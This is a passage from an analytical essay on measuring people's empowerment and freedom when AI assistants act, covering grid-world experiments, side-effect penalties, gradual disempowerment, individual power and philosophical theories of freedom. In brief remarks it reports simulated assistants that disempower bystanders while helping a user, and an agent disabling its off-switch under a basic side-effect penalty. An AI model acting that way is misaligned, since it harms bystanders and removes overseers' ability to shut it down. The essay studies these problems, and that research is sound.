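That explanation is incomplete, because random interference can reduce the user's empowerment even when it is expected. If a housemate tosses a coin to decide whether to bolt a door, the person on the other side has 0.32 bits of empowerment, and would have 1 bit if someone could keep the housemate away from the bolt. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore have a reason to restrain the housemate. The reference policy may also partly explain the low rate of 27 per cent. A random assistant with the same powers would sometimes freeze the bystander too, which would lower the standard that the trained assistant has to meet.

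### Including the bystander in the objective

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise *joint empowerment*, the unweighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts in which people had to collect a key before they could earn a reward at their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, or 96 per cent. This is far above the 27–56 per cent in the main experiment, so no single rate describes how often this objective disempowers bystanders.

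The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The comparison was with the assistant that ignored the bystander, so a rise does not mean the bystander regained the reference level. Across the 106 layouts, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less. In one layout the researchers describe in detail, both people still had more empowerment and reward than with a random assistant.

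Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not determine how much weight each person should get. Equal weights are also a choice, and they have the weakness of any sum of bits. An assistant that maximised the sum would leave the cart alone if the user could gain four places, but move it if the user could gain seven. The assistant also has to know which actions every bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

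### Limits of the experiment

The published estimation method differs from the formal definition in that it varies only the person's first action, with equal probabilities, and then lets everyone move at random until the third step. In the corridor with k = 2, this approach gives 0.61 bits in the centre and 0.21 at the end, compared with capacities of 2.32 and 1.58. The centre still scores higher in this case, but the estimates leave out most of what a person could achieve by planning.

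The calculation also assumes that the assistant moves at random. Suppose an assistant steps into a doorway whenever the bystander approaches. Under this assumption, the bystander seems likely to get through from a few cells away, and the blockage appears in the result only once the assistant is in the way. Calculating empowerment with the assistant's real policy would reveal the loss earlier.

The people in the simulation do not adapt. A real bystander might choose another route, ask the assistant to move or complain to its owner, and any of these could reduce the loss. People might also give up and stay away, which would make the loss last longer. The layouts are also not a sample of real buildings, because the program that generated them puts the user in a spot with few exits and places boxes beside it to give the assistant something to do. Disempower-Grid shows that helping one person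 can unintentionally reduce another's influence, but its percentages can't be applied elsewhere.

### How side-effect measures differ

The measures from side-effect research might seem able to replace empowerment in these comparisons. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, starts with a value R(x; y) between 0 and 1 for how easily an agent can get from state x to state y. It then averages the losses over all states:

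$$d_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big).$$

Here, s is the current state, s′ is the state used for comparison, and |S| is the number of states. States that have become easier to reach do not offset states that have become harder to reach.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, uses a set of additional reward functions instead of states. Its penalty for action a is

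$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where Q_i is the most reward the agent could expect under the i-th function after a particular action, and ∅ means doing nothing. In their small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated functions were enough to discourage side effects, although the basic version did not stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. The penalty also covers gains in ability, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to earn rewards.

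As Heitzig and Potham point out, both measures describe what the AI agent can still do, whereas the question here is what people can do. For example, if the assistant can roll the cart back at any time, it can still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability with no discount for delay is zero. But the bystander has lost 2 bits for as long as the cart stays there.

Calculating reachability from the bystander's own actions would detect the cart but would still differ from empowerment. Suppose a bus carries the bystander through the same four places in a fixed order, whatever the bystander does. Every place remains reachable, but the bystander has 0 bits of empowerment because no action changes where they are at any moment. Yang and colleagues cite this kind of loss of influence as a reason to measure empowerment.

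Reachability has an advantage over empowerment when someone's options are exchanged for others. If the bystander loses access to a kitchen, a bathroom, an office and an exit, and gains access to four empty cupboards, their empowerment is still 2 bits, but relative reachability counts the four losses. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) similarly objects that a loss measured in bits doesn't show what the person can still attain. A report on a bystander should therefore list the lost outcomes as well as the lost bits.

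### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People have this influence partly because they vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, companies and governments will have less reason to respond to what people want.

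Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking this with indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation. They leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone.

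Empowerment could help to make that distinction in particular institutions. Suppose an office decides whether to grant appeals, and applicants can submit strong or weak evidence:

| Who decides | Granted with strong evidence | Granted with weak evidence | Applicant's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| An AI system that uses the evidence | 99% | 1% | 0.92 bits |
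| An AI system that ignores the evidence | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

If half of the applicants submit strong evidence, the office grants half of the appeals in all three cases. With either AI system, AI makes 100 per cent of the decisions. Neither statistic would show that one system gives applicants more influence and the other takes all of it away. The office could measure the difference by submitting test cases with randomly chosen evidence.

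Influence over one's own case is not influence over the rules, however. Applicants could gain bits under the new system while citizens lost any say in what counts as strong evidence, so the two need separate observations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes the loss that would matter most here, a narrowing of the actions through which people can influence the systems that exclude them. (The paper's own term, "situational disempowerment", has a different meaning, which it separates from diminished agency.)

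Kulveit and colleagues also describe *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose economic influence compared with AI systems. A person's empowerment may not change when this happens. A measure would detect this loss only if the list of those affected included the AI systems.

The first obstacle to measuring a whole society's empowerment is deciding who the agent is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control loop. Adding up individuals' empowerment does not solve this, because the sum leaves out what people can do together. Suppose 101 people vote on a proposal, and each person's calculation treats the other votes as coin tosses. One vote decides the result only when the other 100 split evenly, which happens 8 per cent of the time. Each voter then has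 0.0046 bits of empowerment over the result. These add up to 0.46 bits, whereas the voters would have 1 bit if they coordinated. With a million voters, each would have less than a millionth of a bit, so no one's empowerment would fall noticeably if the government began to ignore the vote.

The calculation would also need a causal model of how an economy or a state responds to actions that people have never tried. Even with such a model, the calculation would be far beyond present methods. Shah and colleagues' simulated flock had only 125 agents, each controlling just its own direction under known rules. Heitzig and Potham note that world models too large for exact calculation need other methods, which they leave to future work.

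No one can observe the same society without AI, so the reference has to come from a model or from the past. A reference that keeps moving forward can hide a gradual loss. Suppose each update of a public service removes 5 per cent of the outcomes a person can choose between. Measured against the previous version, the loss is only 0.07 bits per update, which could easily be within the error of an estimate. After 20 updates, the person has lost 64 per cent of the original outcomes, or 1.48 bits, and only a comparison with the original service would show it.

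## Checking whether more bits help people reach their goals

The bystander still had 2 bits of empowerment after losing a kitchen, a bathroom, an office and an exit and gaining four empty cupboards. We can check whether bits are useful to a person by listing the goals they might have, estimating how likely they would be to reach each one if they tried, and comparing those probabilities with the number of bits.

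Suppose a person on the ground floor wants to reach one of four upper floors, and the building has three lifts. Lift A has a button for each floor, but it goes to the chosen floor only 81 per cent of the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random. Lift B reaches only two of the four floors, but its two buttons always work. Lift C has one button that leads to the first or second floor with equal probability, and another that leads to the third or fourth with equal probability.

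| Lift | Chance of reaching each floor, for someone who wants to go there | Empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81%, 81%, 81%, 81% | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| B | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

All three lifts provide 1 bit of empowerment, but most people would prefer lift A. Someone whose office is on a floor that lift B skips would prefer lift C to lift B.

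### Individual power

The last two columns show the measure that Heitzig and Potham propose. It starts with a person's capability to attain a goal g from state s:

$$C(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\,\mathbf{1}(g \text{ attained})\big].$$

The indicator **1** is 1 if the person attains the goal and 0 otherwise, and τ is the number of steps until success is certain. As before, γ is a discount factor. When γ = 1, C is the probability of success. The goal can be a place to reach, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow goals such as "never enter the room", which a person attains only when the time runs out.

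*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all candidate goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can freely choose any of k goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ k bits of individual power. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. With ζ = 1, lifts B and C have the same individual power. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1 because they want two certain outcomes to count for more than two coin tosses. They favour ζ = 2, which gives lift C a score of 0. If a lift went to a random floor whichever button the person pressed, individual power with ζ = 2 would be −2 bits, while empowerment would be 0.

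Individual power also depends on how people behave. Heitzig and Potham model a person who sometimes picks the wrong item from a menu, and more often when the menu is longer. At one level of accuracy, the person gets the item they want 51 per cent of the time from a menu of 20 and 17 per cent of the time from a menu of 100. Empowerment rises from 4.32 to 6.64 bits with the longer menu. Individual power falls from 2.40 to 1.51 bits when the exponent ζ is 2, but rises from 3.36 to 4.08 bits when ζ is 1. The direction depends on ζ because the longer menu hurts people who want one of the original 20 items and helps those who want one of the other 80.

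### From attainment to empowerment

In a preprint dated November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. They state that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted the text, derived the mathematics and wrote the code, while one of the researchers directed the work and revised the prose. The proofs are short and rely on standard results, and readers can check the small examples by hand.

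Goal revelation is the number of bits that an observer learns, on average, about which goal a person was pursuing:

$$\text{Rev}(s) = I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s).$$

G is the person's goal, which the observer does not know, and ξ is the trajectory. If the observer initially considers N goals equally likely, revelation cannot exceed log₂ N bits, no matter how many other things the person can influence.

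The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; E(s).$$

B is a lower bound calculated from individual power. The third quantity is the directed information from actions to trajectory under the person's actual behaviour. E is empowerment in its broadest form, which lets the person react along the way and counts the whole trajectory. The stiff door from earlier, which opens half of the time when pushed, illustrates each step. If a person is equally likely to want the door open or closed, and pushes or waits accordingly, they succeed half of the time when they want it open and always when they want it closed.

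The first inequality comes from guessing the goal by looking at what the person achieved. An observer who sees an open door guesses that the person wanted it open, and otherwise guesses that they wanted it closed. This guess is right whenever the person succeeds, which happens 75 per cent of the time on average. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, says that someone who guesses wrong with probability e has at most

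$$h(e) + e \log_2 (N-1)$$

bits of uncertainty left, where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second is the uncertainty about which of the other N − 1 goals it was if the guess is wrong. Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty gives the floor:

$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I(s)}}{N}.$$

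With ζ = 1, e is the average chance of failure. If people succeed no more often than chance (1/N), the floor is zero. For the door, e is 0.25 and the floor is 0.19 bits, while the true goal revelation is 0.31 bits. The argument requires mutually exclusive goals, because otherwise one result could fit several goals.

The second inequality holds because a person's goal can affect the world only through their actions. Actions can also respond to events, so the proof uses directed information, which leaves out the influence of events on actions. The two sides differ when people behave randomly. For example, someone who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes adds information to the trajectory that is unrelated to their goal. In the door example, the goal fully determines the action, so both quantities are 0.31 bits.

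The last inequality holds because the maximum is taken over all possible behaviours, including the person's actual behaviour. The person pushes half of the time, but pushing 40 per cent of the time would give the maximum, 0.32 bits.

Only the floor has to be below empowerment. Individual power can be higher than empowerment, as it is for the door, where individual power is 0.58 bits with ζ = 1.

The chain shows that low empowerment limits how often a person can reach their goals. With 1 bit, a person who has one of four mutually exclusive goals can attain it at most about 81 per cent of the time on average, which is the rate lift A achieves. With 0 bits, the limit is 25 per cent, the rate expected by chance. The theorem assumes that the observer and everyone involved can see the full state, and that the person keeps one goal throughout. If the calculation uses a model of the person's behaviour,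 the result applies to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

### Influence that serves no goal

A high value guarantees much less. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which a person starts in a hub that has a board of seven switches and four rooms around it. Each of the four candidate goals is to reach a different room. At each of three steps, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. An assistant decides whether the doors or the switches work.

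If only the switches work, each step has eight distinguishable results, because the person can flip one of seven switches or leave the board unchanged. Three steps give 8³ = 512 trajectories, so empowerment is 9 bits, but the person can't reach any of the rooms. If only the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step and stay there, or remain in the hub for all three steps. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, so empowerment is 3.70 bits, and the person can reach any goal with certainty.

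| What works | Chance of attaining each goal | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches | 0% | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Four doors | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.70 |

The useless board's empowerment is therefore 5.30 bits higher. A board with only two switches would still score higher, with 27 trajectories and 4.75 bits. With seven switches, each additional step adds 3 bits to the board's empowerment, so its advantage has no upper limit.

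Counting whole trajectories inflates the 9-bit figure, but the board still scores higher than the doors if the observation covers only the final state. The person can then produce 64 different patterns on the board (6 bits) or use the doors to end up in one of five places (2.32 bits). The order reverses if the observation includes only the person's location, because the board then scores 0 and the doors still score 2.32. But only someone who already knows that the switches don't matter would have a reason to leave them out.

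### The right signal and the wrong outcome

Goal revelation identifies the board as useless, but it can stay high even when a person never reaches their goal. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals and a button for each. The right button achieves the goal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise produces a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal whenever the button works, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Now someone swaps the wires, so that each button does what the other used to do, and the person keeps pressing the same button for the same goal. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal 90 per cent of the time, so revelation remains at 0.9 bits, although the person's chance of success has fallen from 90 per cent to zero.

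Empowerment doesn't change either. If the two buttons are the person's only actions and they press once, it is 0.9 bits before and after the swap. Mutual information depends on how well an observer can tell the cases apart, which swapping their labels doesn't affect. Individual power, however, depends on the labels. With ζ = 1, it falls from 0.85 bits to minus infinity because the sum inside the logarithm becomes zero.

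Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, made the same point about a keyboard with scrambled keys. Each key still produces its own character, so the information from keys to characters is the same as on an ordinary keyboard. To solve this, they reward an interface for consistent commands as well as for influence, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. Their score covers both by measuring the mutual information between a person's command and the accompanying change of state.

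They tested this score on 540,000 time steps of data from earlier studies in which people typed by looking at buttons, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. In four of the five datasets, people with higher scores also did better at their tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.43. This is direct evidence that bits can indicate whether real people succeed, although the score measures actual behaviour rather than capacity.

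One of the Lunar Lander datasets first gave a strong negative correlation. An assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but preserved their influence over the rest of the game. The correlation became positive when Reddy and colleagues measured information about the final state instead. They needed the players' real results to discover this, so the average correlation of 0.43 may be too high an estimate for situations where nobody knows how well people are doing.

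Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to use a computer mouse whose movements a program had rotated by a random angle. The program tried different angles to find the one with the highest score. It usually ended up with either a normal mouse or one that was exactly reversed. The researchers explain that people find a reversed mouse easy to understand and compensate for.

This limits what the swapped buttons show, because attainment is zero only if the person never adapts. Someone who notices the swap can press the other button and succeed 90 per cent of the time again. The problem is more serious when people get no feedback. Suppose a voting machine swaps the votes for two candidates. Voters don't see how it records their votes, so they keep pressing the button for the candidate they support. Their commands are perfectly consistent, so even the score that rewards consistency would not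 reveal the fault.

### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the switches and the swapped buttons as extreme cases to separate the measures. To test less contrived situations, they simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person takes one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with randomly generated probabilities. Every outcome counts as a goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

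In all 50,000 states, the quantities were in the order the theorem requires. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. Observers started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Noise accounted for 1.69 bits of what they failed to learn, and the other 0.14 bits arose because the same action was sometimes best for two goals.

The researchers then compared how the measures ranked the 50 states of each environment. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones:

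| Measures | Rank agreement (τ) | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | not reported |

In this simulation, the floor ranks states in the same order as individual power, so the last row is the most direct comparison of bits with attainment. A τ of 0.58 means that empowerment and individual power put about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order. Someone who chose between two states by their empowerment would therefore pick the one with less individual power about one time in five.

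The 57.8 per cent agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they describe it as close to a coin flip, because two random choices among 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time. The state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment, so even the mismatches were close.

However, the simulation excludes both problems that make the measures disagree. Every outcome is a goal, so it has nothing like the useless switches, and the person knows what each action does, so it has nothing like the swapped buttons. The researchers acknowledge that adding either problem could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The agreement between empowerment and goal revelation also fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real environments have far more outcomes and actions,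 including many outcomes that nobody wants.

### Who chooses the goals

A defender of empowerment can reply that any list of goals is a guess. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that people may not know their own goals, may act against them or may change them, and that an assistant that pursues a wrong guess can do serious harm. It proposes increasing people's effective empowerment, and proves that over a long enough horizon this sets a lower limit on the reward they obtain on average. The theorem assumes that people can eventually reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread uniformly over the states.

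Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice, individual power is at least as high as empowerment if every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person always takes the best action. With E bits of empowerment, the chances of attaining each goal then add up to at least 2^E, so 3 bits guarantee at least the equivalent of eight certain goals.

The defender's first point, that goals are unknown, is weaker than it seems because individual power only requires knowing what a person might want, not what they do want. Heitzig and Potham developed this measure partly because they also doubt that an AI system can reliably infer people's goals.

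The second part, that there are very many possible goals, depends on treating every outcome as a goal. In the world with the switches, this changes whether the doors or the switches give more individual power. If each of the four rooms is a goal, the doors give 2 bits and the switches give minus infinity. If each final state is a goal, the doors give 2.32 bits and the switches give 6. The theorems are correct, but they apply to such a world only if a pattern of switches is as likely to matter to someone as getting into a room.

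Someone still has to choose the goals on a shorter list, and how finely those goals are divided can decide which action scores higher. Suppose a person is in a cold hallway, and an assistant can either unlock four rooms or turn on the heating and let the person set the temperature. If the list has two temperature goals, "mild" and "warm", unlocking the rooms scores higher, at 2 bits to 1. If each of 20 temperature settings is a separate goal, turning on the heating scores higher, at 4.32 bits to 2. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort their measure, and that people could manipulate it.

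They suggest avoiding a separate list by turning every state in the environment model into a goal. The result then depends on the model's level of detail instead. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) had considered single-state goals too specific for complex environments, because the measure would behave badly when someone refined the model. They preferred a list of broader goals, such that every possible course of events fulfils at least one of them.

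Evaluators therefore have to judge what matters. With empowerment, they do this partly by choosing what to observe, and leaving out the switches has much the same effect as leaving them off a list of goals. An explicit list makes the judgement easier to see and dispute, especially if the people affected help to write it before anyone compares the assistants. Otherwise, an evaluator could choose goals that make a preferred assistant look good. Heitzig and Potham also warn that errors in training the AI system's environment model or in choosing the possible goals could make both convenient but inaccurate, and so lead to "wishful thinking". A report should give the chance of attaining each goal alongside the bits, and should check whether the ranking stays the same with a coarser list and a finer one.

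## Checking whether more bits mean more freedom

Reaching one's goals is only part of what people mean by freedom. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. Suppose it is the only job open to her in one society, and in another she picks it from a wide range of good jobs. She gets the same job either way, but most people would say the wide range makes her freer. Empowerment is also higher with the wide range if the observation is Jill's job, because one possible job gives 0 bits and eight give 3 bits.

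How much freedom someone has is separate from how much that freedom is worth. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) criticises economists for confusing the two. If a person lost every option except the one they would have picked anyway, they would be as well off as before, according to standard economic theory. Sen argues that even if this is right, it does not follow that they are as free as before. Theories of freedom disagree about both the amount of freedom and its worth, and each theory suggests a question to ask about a measured gain in bits.

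### How many options are there?

The simplest theory counts options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible-looking axioms leave no alternative to what they call the "naive principle" of counting. The axioms compare *menus*, which are sets of options from which a person picks one:

1. *Anonymity*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
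2. *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing the same option from both, does not change how they rank.

Write A ≽ B for "A offers at least as much freedom as B", and |A| for the number of options in A. If the ranking is also consistent, in the sense that A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C, then the axioms hold only for

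$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|.$$

The proof starts with menus of one option. Let a, b, c and d be four jobs. By anonymity, {a} and {b} offer equal freedom, and independence lets us add c to both, so {a, c} and {b, c} also offer equal freedom. Likewise, {c} and {d} offer equal freedom, so adding b to both shows that {b, c} and {b, d} do too. Therefore {a, c} and {b, d} offer equal freedom, although they have no job in common. Repeating the argument shows that all menus of the same size offer equal freedom, and strict monotonicity ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

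In a deterministic world where each option leads to a different observation, empowerment is log₂ |A|, where |A| is the number of options. It rises with |A|, so it ranks menus exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem requires. But the theorem's axioms don't support the bit scale, on which each doubling of the options adds one bit, because the number of options and its square would rank menus the same way.

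In a noisy world, even the ranking loses this support. The stiff door opens on only half of all pushes. Someone who can only push has 0 bits, and so does someone who can only wait. If each of them also gets a key that always opens the door, the person who can wait or use the key has 1 bit, while the person who can push or use the key has only 0.32 bits. Adding the same option to two equal menus has made them unequal, which violates independence. Foster mentions a related criticism by Walter Bossert, that Pattanaik and Xu assume people always get exactly the option they choose.

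Foster also tests which axiom is responsible for the result. He lets an extra option leave freedom unchanged, and he requires independence only when options are added. The rankings that satisfy these weaker conditions all count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. Freedom might stop growing after the tenth breakfast cereal, for example, but it still would not matter what the cereals were. Foster concludes that anonymity is responsible for the theorem, because it excludes all information about the options. He finds counting hard to criticise if no such information exists. Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment for roughly that situation, but someone who evaluates an assistant usually knows a good deal about its user's options.

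Counting options matches the way many people use the word "freedom". Ferreira et al., in *Freedom counts*, asked people in several countries to compare menus as outside observers. A large majority ranked the menus by size when asked about freedom, but their rankings varied considerably when they were asked about welfare. If an assistant gives someone more options, it may therefore be fair to say that the person has more freedom in the everyday sense, but this doesn't show that they are better off.

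### Are the options good, and do they differ?

In later work, Sen objected that a choice among bad options offers less freedom than a choice among good ones. A choice of three damp flats gives a tenant 1.58 bits, the same as a choice of three sound ones, and a fourth damp flat would raise the figure to 2 bits. The objection applies most clearly to anonymity. A person who can only stay in prison and a person who can only stay at home both have 0 bits. Foster argues that anyone who knows people's preferences needs a reason to ignore those preferences here.

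Ranking menus by their best option solves this problem, but then Jill's single job offers as much freedom as the wide range. One cautious rule in Foster's survey combines the two rankings. A change counts as a gain only if the number of options or the quality of the best one rises and neither falls. If an assistant hid the engineering job from Jill and found her four jobs that she likes less, her empowerment would rise from 0 to 2 bits. Under the rule, this would be neither a gain nor a loss, because the two rankings disagree.

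Jill may not know what she will want, so even options she never chooses can have value. Suppose she might come to prefer either engineering or teaching. Foster's *effective freedom* compares menus under every preference a person might have, and one menu offers more freedom only if it is never worse and sometimes better. A menu of engineering and teaching therefore offers more freedom than a menu of engineering and three jobs she would never prefer to either, although the first has 1 bit and the second has 2. When the possible preferences include every ordering, a count based on effective freedom becomes a plain count of options. Counting options is therefore most defensible when we know nothing about a person's preferences.

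It may be impossible to satisfy every reasonable intuition about the value of choice. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out five conditions and argues that they conflict:

- A menu has some value as a choice if rational people could disagree about its best option.
- Adding an option that every rational person would rank below the existing ones does not raise that value.
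- Adding an option never lowers it.
- A single option has no value as a choice.
- The ranking of menus is consistent.

If every option has a distinguishable outcome, deterministic empowerment satisfies all of these conditions except the one about inferior options. For example, an extra flat still adds bits even if it is so damp that no rational tenant would choose it. Anyone who reports a gain in empowerment should therefore check how much of it remains when the options nobody would take are excluded.

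A count can also miss variety. Ryan's *Freedom of Opportunity* (2012) describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu to sort options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and to count the smallest number of groups that covers the menu. A kitchen, a bathroom, an office and an exit would make four groups, while four empty cupboards would make one. Similarity does not always divide options into clearly separate groups. If a heater has settings of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, and people can feel a difference of two degrees but not one, each setting is similar to its neighbours but 18 is not similar to 20. The smallest number of groups is then three.

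Empowerment can account for similarity if the evaluator gives similar outcomes the same observation, or adds enough noise to blur small differences. The evaluator then has a reason to choose a particular noise level. Ryan also describes an approach by Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert that treats options as points in space and measures the range they cover. One of its axioms implies that an option between existing ones adds no freedom. Someone who can set a heater to 16 or 26 degrees would gain no freedom from a setting of 21, even though they would probably prefer it.

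Ian Carter's view gives more support to counting options. As Garnett explains, Carter distinguishes the *specific* value of a freedom, such as the freedom to practise a religion, from its *non-specific* value, which it has simply as freedom. Carter holds that freedom has value apart from the value of the particular things a person is free to do. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects this and argues that freedom only enables other things to have value. For example, a gift has to be voluntary to be worth much as a gift, but on the paper's view the freedom to withhold it adds no further value.

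If Carter is right, a gain in bits can be worth something even when nobody can name a use for the new options. This is a reason not to dismiss such gains, especially over long periods, when people's wants may change. But the gain may still be small, and some options may contribute more than others, so a higher bit count alone cannot justify preferring seven useless switches to four open rooms.

### What can this person do with them?

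To assess people's choices, Sen proposes looking at what they can do and be, which he calls functionings, instead of what they own. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one has a disability that prevents cycling, only the other can use the bicycle to get around. Likewise, someone with a high metabolic rate needs more food, and therefore more money, to be as well nourished as others. In Foster's summary, a person's *capabilities* are the real freedoms to achieve beings and doings that they value and have reason to value.

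Empowerment can reflect whether a person is able to use a bicycle if the environment model describes that person's own body. Owning a bicycle then adds no bits for someone who can't ride it, as long as the observation is where the person ends up. A model of an average user would not distinguish people who can ride from people who can't.

Empowerment also has an advantage over asking people how satisfied they are. Sen points out that a disabled person may take pleasure in small things and come to terms with being unable to move about, so a measure of happiness would understate what the person lacks. Capacity does not change when people lower their expectations, although effective empowerment can change.

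Sen's comparison of fasting and starving shows the same difference. A fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat. If the observation is whether the person has eaten, the capacity is 1 bit for the fasting person and 0 for the starving person. Effective empowerment is 0 for both if the fasting person is certain not to eat. Sen argues that losing access to food would be a loss even to someone who had decided not to eat, because they could no longer fast.

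But a count of bits doesn't measure whether people have reason to value what they can do. Sen accepts that combining different capabilities into one figure requires weights, and that choosing them is unavoidably a value judgement. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their measure draws on the capability approach, but they avoid a list of fundamental capabilities because it is difficult to compile. Empowerment also avoids such a list, by giving a new hat and a new route out of poverty the same weight.

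A person can even gain a capability and lose bits. Suppose a town's water makes people ill unless they boil it. If the observation is whether a resident falls ill, the resident has 1 bit of empowerment. The town then cleans the supply, and nobody falls ill whether they boil the water or not. The resident's empowerment drops to 0 bits, just as it would if the water made everyone ill even when boiled.

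Sen would count clean water as a gain in freedom, even when a public programme provides it, because he counts being able to avoid preventable illness and early death as part of freedom. In 1984, South Africa's income per head was more than six times Sri Lanka's ($2,340 against $360), but its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka. Sen credits much of Sri Lanka's higher life expectancy to public food distribution and health care. He admits that life expectancy measures an achievement and not a freedom, but argues that almost everyone takes the chance to live longer.

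Observing more of the resident's situation over a longer horizon would capture part of their gain, because healthy people can do more. Still, an assistant that reliably prevents a harm may lower a person's measured empowerment by making their precautions unnecessary. Anyone reporting such a loss should state which outcome has become certain and whether the person would have wanted that.

### Who could take the options away?

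Empowerment measures the loss of an option but not its cause, so a bolt that has rusted shut removes as many bits as one that a landlord has closed. Sen thinks the cause matters, because he finds it especially objectionable when one person deliberately violates another's freedom. But he also rejects looking only at interference. A person who goes hungry because of low wages may have suffered no interference, yet is not free to eat well.

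Philip Pettit's work raises a different problem, about options a person still has. His example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as they please, but only because the master allows it. Pettit therefore defines freedom as *non-domination*, which requires that nobody has the power to interfere at will. List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, similarly require the absence of constraints to be *robust*, meaning that it does not depend on favourable circumstances.

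Empowerment treats the master's behaviour as part of the environment. If the master always gives permission in the model, the slave scores as high as a free person with the same opportunities. The same happens with an obedient assistant. Suppose a user is in one of a building's eight rooms, and an assistant opens any door on request. The user has 3 bits of empowerment. If the assistant refused every request, the user would have 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure has this weakness too, because it calculates a person's chance of reaching each goal under the AI system's given policy.

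A partial repair, offered here as a suggestion and not as an established measure, is to report a second figure for the least favourable policy that the assistant could adopt:

$$E_k^{\min}(s) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} E_k(s \mid \pi).$$

Π is the set of policies that the assistant could follow without the person's consent, including any that its developer could install in an update. Three versions of the building show what the second figure adds:

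| Who controls the doors | Obedient assistant | Least favourable policy |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant controls them all | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| The user also has keys to three other rooms | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| The user can override the assistant at every door | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The set of assistant policies has to include random ones. Suppose a person has two reliable buttons, and an assistant can either leave their wires alone or swap them. The person's empowerment is 1 bit under either policy, so the minimum is 1 bit. If the assistant can also toss a coin each time to decide whether to swap the wires, the minimum is 0, which better describes someone who can't tell what a button will do.

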